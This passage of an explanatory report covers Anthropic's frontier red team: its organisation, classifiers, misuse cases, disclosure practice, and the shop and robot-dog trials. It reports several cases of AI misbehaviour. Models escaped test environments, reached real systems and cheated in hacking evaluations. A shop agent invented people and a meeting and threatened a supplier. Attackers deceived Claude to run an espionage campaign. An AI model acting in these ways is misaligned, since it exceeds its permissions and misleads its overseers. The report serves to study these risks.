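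A team close to research can probably get new models sooner and persuade engineers to fix the problems it finds. Anthropic's arrangement makes it easier to bring findings to officials and the public. It also helps with checking the team's work. The red team wrote the capability report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it. If the critics reported to the technical leaders, as Goldman says Anthropic's other safety teams did, the two groups had at least partly separate managers, and neither had an obvious reason to be lenient with the other.

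The team's effect on releases doesn't seem to have depended much on which department it belonged to. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the team was part of both policy and research, and withheld Claude Mythos Preview a month after the team moved to the Institute. Two cases are too few to prove much, especially as Anthropic had rewritten its release policy between them. But the executives' willingness to listen to the team probably mattered more than its department.

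Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Goldman that Anthropic's seriousness would depend on whether it put its business interests second when its policy team raised legitimate concerns about national security. This is a better test than the organisation chart, but Lin said nobody could know the answer in September 2025 and that it would depend on who was in charge when the time came.

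Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is the best evidence so far that it would pass, because it gave up sales of its most capable model to the general public, at least for a time. The evidence against this is its February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, which dropped an earlier promise to pause. The case would be harder if the red team wanted to hold back a model when a rival was about to release one just as capable.

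## How does its work differ from that of the safeguards and threat-intelligence teams?

The frontier red team can warn Anthropic's leaders about a model, while the safeguards team guards the model once customers are using it. Threat intelligence, a group within safeguards, investigates the people who misuse Claude anyway.

| | Frontier red team | Safeguards | Threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
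| Question | What could a model do in the wrong hands, or on its own? | How can Anthropic prevent misuse of a released model? | Who is misusing Claude now? |
| What it works from | New models, often without safeguards, and advice from outside specialists | The company's rules on use, test results and live conversations | Odd account activity, hacker forums and other organisations' reports |
| What it produces | Tests, forecasts, evidence for release decisions and public research | The usage policy, classifiers, warnings and bans | Investigations, bans, public threat reports and leads for new detection methods |
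| Place in the company | Most likely the Anthropic Institute | Under the technical leaders in September 2025 | Inside safeguards |

The safeguards team deals with many more kinds of harm than the red team does, including child abuse, self-harm and fraud. During the 2024 US election, for example, Anthropic found that Claude might give outdated voting information, and added a banner that sent people to a reliable source. When a classifier detects a likely violation, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in limited cases, stop Claude from answering. It can also warn the user or close the account.

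The groups also have different kinds of evidence. The red team learns what could happen but not how often anyone tries it. Threat intelligence finds real offenders with real victims, but it knows only about the misuse it catches on Claude. If it catches few people, there may be few to catch, or they may be hiding well. Its cases can confirm a worrying test result, but the result could still be right if it finds no cases.

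### The nuclear work, from testing to a classifier

A private company can't easily test what its model knows about nuclear weapons, because the information needed to check the answers is secret. Anthropic asked the government to do the testing. From April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such a setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later moved to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran until February 2025.

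Anthropic contributed its methods as well as its models. In the red team's March 2025 progress report, Anthropic wrote that it had shared its approaches to finding and reducing risks from other kinds of weapons, and that the NNSA had adapted them. Those approaches probably came from the red team, which had done much of the earlier work.

The company did not publish the pilot's findings. Goldman wrote in September 2025 that the models could not reveal sensitive nuclear information, but readers cannot check this.

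After a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list in a form it could lawfully share with Anthropic, whose policy and safeguards teams used it to build a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.

Because the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 test prompts (the figure is from FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments and repeated the process.

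Anthropic reported that in this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) rounded the last figure to 96 per cent when the company announced the classifier on 21 August 2025.

The lack of false alarms in the test is weak evidence that they would be rare in real use. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so harmful prompts must have made up about 73 per cent of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 50 would still have about a one in five chance of making no mistakes on those 80. Real users ask harmless questions about nuclear subjects far more often than they try to build a bomb, so even that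 error rate could produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began running it on part of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. That made it a fair test, but Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were, and the testers had made them deliberately alarming, so a careful attacker would be harder to spot.

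The NNSA did the testing and the safeguards team helped to build the classifier, but it isn't clear how much of it the frontier red team built. The red team belonged to the policy division at the time, so it may have been part of the "policy" half of the partnership. It at least helped to publicise the classifier, since Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* refers readers to the red team's blog for the full account.

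### How the biology findings led to constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains constitutional classifiers using a constitution, a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. The idea of putting a filter around Claude goes back to the 2023 biology project, but Anthropic needed a stronger filter as its models improved.

The red team's trials with people in early 2025 had produced mixed results, but Anthropic didn't wait for clearer ones. In March, it cited the biology research as one reason for thinking that its models were getting closer to the ASL-3 threshold. It was therefore investing more in protections, including constitutional classifiers, so that they would be ready in time.

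Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers switched on. The new head of safeguards wrote in a forum recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, that the team's classifiers and probes (tools that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity) checked every turn of every conversation with Opus.

Safeguards has to make harder distinctions than the red team does. The red team can ask a model how to do something dangerous and mark the answer right or wrong. Safeguards' classifiers have to block an attacker while letting through a biology student who asks nearly the same question. The head of safeguards thought this was especially hard with hacking, because legitimate security work can look much like an attack. Safeguards therefore considers the user's account as well as the question and Claude's answer.

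Government teams from the United States and Britain tested early versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the release of Opus 4. They found weaknesses before and after the release, and Anthropic used these findings to strengthen the classifiers, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

One commenter on the recruiting post doubted that this work was the best use of a talented person's time. The commenter argued that classifiers do nothing about stolen or downloadable models, and that the best downloadable models were only six to twelve months behind the leaders. The commenter also thought that the risk of models pursuing their own goals was greater and more neglected. The head of safeguards agreed that work on that risk was "super important", but replied that good protections at one company encourage others to copy them. The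 head of safeguards had previously worked at Google DeepMind and recalled being influenced there by what Anthropic did.

The commenter's objection is a strong argument against relying on classifiers alone. It also strengthens the case for publishing the red team's findings. If other companies' models are likely to gain the same ability within a year, governments and laboratories need the warning however well Anthropic's own classifiers work.

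### The misuse report of August 2025

Information also flows in the other direction, from real misuse to new protections. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes several criminal schemes and credits their discovery to the threat-intelligence team, which works with the rest of safeguards to improve defences. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* names Jacob Klein as the team's head.

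In the most serious case, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Klein told The Verge that one person could now do what might previously have taken a team.

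Other offenders seemed to depend on Claude for skills they lacked. Someone in Britain sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200, but apparently couldn't write the difficult parts without help. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies and earned money for their government. Anthropic said they couldn't do basic technical work or write a professional email without Claude.

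In response, Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for the kind of activity in the extortion case. It also introduced new ways of detecting malicious software and shared technical clues with other organisations. In a separate case, automated checks caught a group of North Korean hackers before they sent Claude any messages.

These cases bear directly on the red team's main worry about hacking in early 2025, which was that Claude would help unskilled attackers do more damage. The offenders appeared to be unskilled and to be doing more damage with Claude's help, which is better evidence of harm than any score on a hacking challenge. But Anthropic judged their skills largely from what they asked Claude to do, and a competent programmer in a hurry may also ask for help with simple things.

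### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's detection systems prompted an investigation that uncovered a much more capable group. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring it. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

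Anthropic made the case public on 13 November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, with a full report under the same title. The company believed this was the first documented large cyberattack to run mostly without human involvement. The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work. They chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but left most of the rest to Claude.

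Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work but did not explain exactly how it measured work. In one example, Claude was active for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. By time alone, the human share would be between 1 and 14 per cent, lower than Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, so the company must have counted something besides hours. The day after its announcement, Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The true rate was often several per second.

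Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

#### What the red team contributed

In the full report, Anthropic credits the investigation to threat intelligence and doesn't mention the red team. The red team seems to have contributed by showing that such an attack was becoming possible. In the shorter announcement, Anthropic mentions earlier "systematic evaluations" in which its models' cyber abilities had doubled in six months. It doesn't name the team that ran them, but the red team is the most likely candidate.

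The campaign also supported the red team's finding, from its work with Carnegie Mellon University, that Claude was much better at attacking networks when it had suitable software. Six months after Anthropic reported that result, the spies had built their own software to direct Claude, relying mostly on freely available tools.

In another respect, the campaign went beyond the red team's main concern, because the attackers were skilled, well resourced and backed by a government. Models can evidently help experts as well as beginners. The attackers' method has since spread, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). By September 2026, the threat-intelligence team had seen it among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

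### Graham's testimony to Congress

The House Homeland Security Committee called Dario Amodei to testify about the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Logan Graham testified instead, under oath, before two of its subcommittees on 17 December 2025, although his team had not led the investigation. The transcript is in the committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

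Graham described the red team's job as building "an early warning system for advanced risks from AI". He said it had tracked models' hacking abilities since late 2022 and sometimes tested other companies' models. In 2023, models could not do most basic hacking tasks. In 2024 they began to do them reliably, and in 2025 they beat people in some competitions. He presented the espionage campaign as part of this trend.

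He told the subcommittees that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. A preliminary estimate was that one person using Claude had done the work of a team of ten. He also cautioned that most of the break-ins failed, people still had to make the main decisions, and the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques.

Graham asked for three things:

- Congress should give a permanent legal basis to the government's testing of new models, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out under voluntary agreements.
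- AI companies and the government should have better channels for sharing information about attacks.
- The industry should put capable models and tools into the hands of people who defend computer systems.

Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden their location, split the work into parts that looked harmless, and deceived the model. Magaziner thought a request to look for weaknesses in a system should raise an immediate alarm. That would catch some attackers but also flag the security staff Graham wanted to help, since they make the same requests every day.

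Some questions fell outside Graham's job. Josh Brecheen, the Republican chairman of one subcommittee, asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked well with Anthropic, so he could thank it. Graham couldn't say and offered to follow up.

Graham was more forthcoming about trade policy. He argued that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, because Anthropic could detect the attackers only while they had to use an American model. Anthropic was lobbying for the same position, and President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. The argument is reasonable, but Graham was speaking for the company as well as for his research, and the red team's tests cannot show that export controls work.

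He continued to brief Congress after Anthropic separated its policy staff from the red team in March 2026. CyberScoop, citing The Hill, reported that he and Josh Tilstra, of the company's national security policy team, later led a closed briefing on Claude Mythos for members.

### Where the lines blur

The three questions describe each group's main work, but the safeguards team also does red teaming. In July 2026 Anthropic advertised for a *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) to look for weaknesses in its products before criminals find them.

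Safeguards also studies what models can do. In August 2025, Anthropic listed "capability uplift testing" for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the team's evaluations, which sounds much like the red team's work. The two teams may share these tests, or safeguards may run its own to check whether its protections work. Earlier, Anthropic tested a tool that let Claude operate a computer and found that it could help people send spam. Safeguards built new ways to detect this before the tool launched.

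The red team, in turn, has helped with defences. In his CV, Graham lists himself as a co-author of the paper that introduced constitutional classifiers. Its first author, Mrinank Sharma, went on to lead the Safeguards Research Team, which Anthropic set up after releasing the classifiers. That team works closely with the wider safeguards organisation. It studies automated red teaming and ways to monitor models for harmful goals of their own.

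The threat-intelligence team has also adopted the red team's central idea, uplift. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic tried to measure how much Claude increased the speed, scale and depth of real attackers' operations. Unlike the red team in its trials, investigators have no comparison group, so they must estimate what an attacker would have managed without Claude. Their estimates are less certain, but they concern people who meant harm.

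The same report covers biological misuse and attempts by Chinese companies to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic wrote that its research found a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even from conversations that barely touched on those subjects. The finding concerns what a model could do, but Anthropic published it in a threat-intelligence report and did not say which team made it.

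Anthropic's other public descriptions leave the boundaries between the teams unclear. In its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety practices, Anthropic (2025) assigned tests of its usage policy to safeguards but did not say which team does red teaming or tests models before release. Its web page on voluntary commitments divides the work in the same way. The company has not explained who decides whether a classifier is strict enough, or whether the red team has to approve a defence built in response to its findings. It also has not described a regular procedure for turning the threat-intelligence team's cases into new tests for the red team.

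## What does the team publish, and what does it hold back?

Anthropic has explained little about how the frontier red team shares its findings with colleagues, but much more about how it shares them with the public. Publishing is part of the team's job. Graham's claim that no other team has the same task is hard to test, because companies seldom publish their teams' instructions. Other companies' publications are easier to check, and by that measure Anthropic is less unusual.

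In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, attempted written tasks related to making a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. GPT-4 helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Two months later, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested its Gemini models for persuasion, hacking and the ability to copy themselves. Both studies came out more than a year before Graham made his claim.

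OpenAI was also quicker to report models acting outside their tests. On 21 July 2026, it disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic published an account of Claude models reaching real systems during hacking tests and encouraged other companies to review their records.

A closer parallel in government is the Red Team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Graham's claim therefore holds only in a narrow form. Anthropic may be the only large AI company with a standing team whose job description includes publicity, but it isn't the only organisation that publishes this kind of evidence.

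### The blog

The team's blog, red.anthropic.com, covers what the most advanced models mean for national security. Anthropic hopes it will be useful to policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers. Anthropic modeled the blog on the informal research updates of its Alignment Science and Interpretability teams, which study how to make models behave as intended and how models work internally. Informal posts can come out quickly, which matters when a new model may make a result outdated within months.

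The blog's two oldest posts are dated June 2025. One describes the toolkit that helped Claude attack simulated networks, and the other describes Claude's month running a shop. A post on hacking tests of Claude 4 followed in July. Yet Goldman reported on 4 September that the team had launched the blog "last month".

Both dates can be right, since the oldest material dates from June but August is the better date for the public launch. When Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier on 21 August, it sent readers to the blog and explained what the site was for, as a company might with a new site. The team probably either posted quietly from June or moved earlier work onto the new site, then began promoting it in August.

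By late November 2026, Anthropic listed 38 articles under the team's name on its main website. Of the company's seven research groups, only Alignment had more, with 51. The total includes more than the team's own experiments. For example, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking, and Klein heads threat intelligence.

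An exact breakdown by subject and year isn't possible, because the main listing gave only a total and the blog's own index is incomplete. As it stood after June 2026, the index had ten posts, eight of them from 2025. Six were about cybersecurity, three about Claude running a shop or helping people with a robot dog, and one about biology. The index omitted at least two long cybersecurity posts from spring 2026, including Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. All five articles that Anthropic featured on the main site in November were about computer security or cryptography. Anthropic still reports its biology tests, but mostly in system cards.

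### What is too sensitive to print?

Graham told Goldman that the team had "worked out a bunch of kinks" over which information it could share and who should deal with it, but he didn't explain the rules. Anthropic has published a detailed policy for software flaws and seems to have no public equivalent for biology.

In biology, the team has published its conclusions and kept the dangerous details private. In July 2023, Anthropic called the details of its first study "highly sensitive", published the main lessons, and briefed governments and other AI laboratories on the rest. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that developers also warn one another about such risks.

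Later system cards gave scores and thresholds as well as conclusions, which let outsiders question how Anthropic interpreted the results. Outsiders still can't see many of the test questions. The public tests are becoming less useful, because models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

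The team also sometimes limits what it tries to find out. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the team tested whether models could work out where people lived from anonymised social-media posts. It blocked any web search that included a user's pseudonym or a passage copied from a post. The team suspected that models would do better with unrestricted searches and more time to build a file on each person, but wanted to be "cautious" about whether and how to check. That limit is sensible, but the published scores may understate the danger as a result.

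#### Software flaws

Developers can usually fix a software flaw. Once enough users have installed the fix, publishing the details does little harm and helps other developers avoid the same mistake. No comparable fix makes it safe to publish the missing steps in making a biological weapon.

Anthropic first reports a flaw privately to the people who maintain the software. When Claude found its first new flaw in the Firefox browser, for example, three researchers checked it before Anthropic reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, with a proposed fix. By the time they had finished, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk without checking each case.

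The waiting periods are about to get shorter. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets these targets for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

| Situation | When Anthropic aims to publish |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | After 30 days, or when a fix is out if that is sooner |
| Less severe flaw | After 45 days, or when a fix is out if that is sooner |
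| Flaw that attackers are already using | After 7 days |
| Full technical details of a fixed flaw | Generally 30 days after the fix |

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 10 January and the maintainers release a fix on 20 January. Anthropic could then announce the flaw at once, but would normally withhold the full technical details until 19 February. Without a fix, it would aim to go public on 9 February anyway, unless it granted an extension. For flaws it reports before 2027, the deadline is 90 days rather than 30. A deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers and lets users protect themselves.

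Anthropic's delay in publishing a technical write-up after a fix may protect users less than it once did, because an attacker with a sufficiently capable model has little need of the write-up. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can find the flaw by studying what the fix changed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the team found that Claude Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours instead of weeks.

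#### Sealed evidence

Secrecy caused a larger problem in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could describe very few of them in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* because more than 99 per cent were still unfixed. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

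As a partial solution, the team published a hash of each of several secret documents. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different code, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the file. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered the text. This proves that Anthropic had written the document by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

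Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these hashes, which had 7,349 entries in early November. By then it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

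Soon after the ledger opened, Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them. The site had shown the same 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks, and he wondered whether Anthropic would keep the ledger up to date. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, so he knows the subject and has a commercial interest in it.

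Anthropic has at least kept updating its dashboard. By November the site listed about 95 flaws by their numbers in the standard public catalogue, including one in the FreeBSD operating system that Garrity had noticed was missing. Anthropic also lowered some of its own totals that month. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) attributes the change mainly to duplicates among the flaws the company had reported.

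### Talks, television and briefings

The team made its first public appearance at the DEF CON hacker convention on 9 August 2025. In a 45-minute talk, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You*, Lucas (2025) described how Claude had finished in the top 3 per cent of PicoCTF, a large hacking contest for students. He also covered Claude's failures, such as inventing the hidden codes it was supposed to find. Lucas told Axios that one challenge in another contest started with an animation of fish swimming across the screen. A person could have stopped it by pressing two keys, but Claude lost track of what it was doing.

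Anthropic had given the story to the press a few days earlier. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reported that Claude was beating nearly all of its human competitors in basic contests. The team's blog post was more restrained, saying that Claude often placed in the top quarter but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the contests varied in difficulty, but the news story made Claude sound more impressive.

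In November 2025, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* gave the team a much larger audience. Graham told the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, that his approach to autonomy was to run "as many weird experiments as possible". CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes one of them, a simulation in which Claude ran a vending business. After closing the business, Claude mistook a continuing $2 fee for a crime and drafted a report to the FBI, which it never sent. Graham said the model had "a sense of moral responsibility", but the draft is better evidence that it had misunderstood an ordinary charge.

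Officials may get more detail than the public does, in private briefings such as those on biology in 2023 and the closed one on Mythos. The public can't tell whether any extra detail supports what the team publishes.

### Does the duty to publish favour striking results?

Goldman observed that the team's work also served as a kind of marketing. A team with a reason to seek attention may be slow to write up its dull results. When Goldman asked Clark about the marketing in 2025, he replied that the team existed to "create better information for all of us" about the risks of powerful AI. He hoped that publishing this information would inspire others to work on those risks, and put safety insights ahead of product ones.

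Anthropic benefited commercially within months. On 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported the team's finding that the model had discovered more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported on Claude Code Security, a new product built on more than a year of the team's research. Anthropic's sales page, *Claude Security*, also advertises the 500 flaws. Finding flaws can make software safer and also sell a product, so this doesn't refute Clark, but it does give Anthropic a financial reason to prefer impressive findings.

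The team has published unimpressive or unwelcome results, including a laboratory trial in which Claude gave no help and the tests in which Claude broke into real systems. These are evidence in Clark's favour. The shopkeeping failures are weaker evidence, because they were funny enough to be good publicity.

One of the team's more striking claims has needed correction. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 cases. They estimated that there would be thousands more high-severity flaws if this rate held for the rest. According to Garrity, Anthropic later acknowledged that Claude had overestimated severity compared with outside assessors. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a sceptic would have expected the error to be an overestimate.

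In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people could already verify some of Anthropic's warnings, while others depended on the future. Most software flaws can be verified now, since a maintainer can reproduce them. But the published findings could all be accurate and still mislead readers if the team had left out the boring ones.

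The most useful evidence would be a complete list of the studies the team has begun, with their results. If most of the unpublished studies found that a model was harmless, the sceptics would be right. If most were too dangerous to publish, the public record would understate the risk. Anthropic now publishes hashes for software flaws. It could do the same for each study's plan before the work starts, then release the plan once it is safe. A trusted outsider would have to read any plans that must stay secret.

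## How did its remit widen in 2025 and 2026?

In early 2025 the team studied biology, hacking and autonomy, mainly through written questions, coding problems and simulated networks. By the end of 2026 it was also watching Claude act in real settings, such as a shop and a warehouse with a robot, because simulations leave out much of what can go wrong. In cybersecurity, it had moved from measuring how well Claude could break into software to helping people repair it.

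### The shop

Anthropic ran Project Vend with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI models. Andon Labs had already written Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business, and they wanted to see how well a model would run a real one. Running a shop is a good test of autonomy because it requires keeping track of money and stock for weeks. Most of the team's other autonomy tests at the time used tasks that would take a person a few hours.

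Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, an office messaging service. It could search the web, keep notes and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without telling the model.

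Claudius quickly found suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for dangerous substances, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero, which employees could get free from a fridge next to it. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its staff discount. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

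On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then made up a meeting at which security had explained the whole thing as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode, which would probably not have shown up in a test lasting an afternoon.

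#### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase in December 2025. By then Claudius had moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had better tools for tracking customers and costs, and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a simple instruction from Anthropic to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

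Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and with those the shop lost the full value of the sale. Cash turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. In one message it calculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Anthropic thought the business might have started making money despite Cash's management.

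Cash's failure suggests that a company using one copy of a model to supervise another may get less protection than it expects. After the first phase, Anthropic had worried that agents built on similar models might all go wrong for the same reasons. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

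Why the shop improved is harder to tell, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its staff grew tired of trying to trick Claudius. To find new people who would try, Anthropic handed the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters, who found creative ways to get things for free.

Anthropic's interest in the shop goes beyond retail because criminals could finance their activities with a model that reliably made money, and a more capable model might have its own reasons to gather resources without human oversight. The second version of Claudius could make ordinary sales at a profit, but people could still talk it into bad decisions by lying to it, and it needed humans to stock the shelves and get it out of trouble. The shop's results in late 2025 therefore gave little reason to think that Claude could support itself among strangers who wanted its money.

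### The robot dog

People did all of Claudius's physical work. For Project Fetch, in August 2025, the team used a robot instead. The idea came partly from the team's existing tests of AI research, including one in which Claude has to train a model to control a simulated four-legged robot.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day trial with eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them experts in robotics. The organisers randomly split them into two teams of four, one working with Claude and one without. Each team had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally with no human steering.

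The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and the team without Claude discarded the easiest one because they believed incorrect advice online. They still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint.

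The team without Claude was faster at two tasks, writing its control program and working out how to track the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser caught the robot just in time.

With only two teams, the one with Claude had a 50% chance of being faster even if Claude made no difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the other team more than it would slow people who had never relied on it. The hint, however, narrowed the gap. The trial is better evidence that Claude helps people get unfamiliar hardware working than of how much it helps.

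#### Claude without the humans

Before the trial, the organisers had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. In June, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that they had given most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands, but did not otherwise help. The times for Opus 4.7 are averages of three trials.

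| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks in the comparison | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

In the last row's task, Opus 4.7 could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but not gently enough to bring it back. People using a handheld controller learned to do this by watching the ball drift and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues thought current Claude models could probably do so too with more time and better tools.

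In less than a year, Claude went from helping people with this work to doing most of it alone, though Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its robotics. Ilie and colleagues had seen the same sequence in hacking, where models first helped people, then needed people's help, and finally worked largely on their own. If that is a general pattern, a trial that measures how much a model helps people can also give early warning of what it will soon do alone. But the robot's low-level movements were already programmed, and the trials didn't test the much harder tasks of designing a robot or teaching one a new way to move.

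Anthropic and Andon Labs have since developed tests of whether models can control a flying drone, including a benchmark called Drone-Bench.

### Hiring for what comes next

In its 2026 job advertisements, the team presents the shop and the robot dog as the start of a larger programme. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* describes the year's focus as self-improving, highly autonomous AI systems, especially ones with "cyberphysical capabilities", meaning they can affect physical machines through software. The engineer would build such systems for study, connect Claude to robots and other hardware, and develop defensive agents that could detect or disrupt hostile ones. In one suggested project, Claude would control several kinds of robot at once.

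After the first robot trial, Anthropic concluded that if its models came close to doing AI research on their own, it would also need to watch for sudden improvements in how well they handle hardware.

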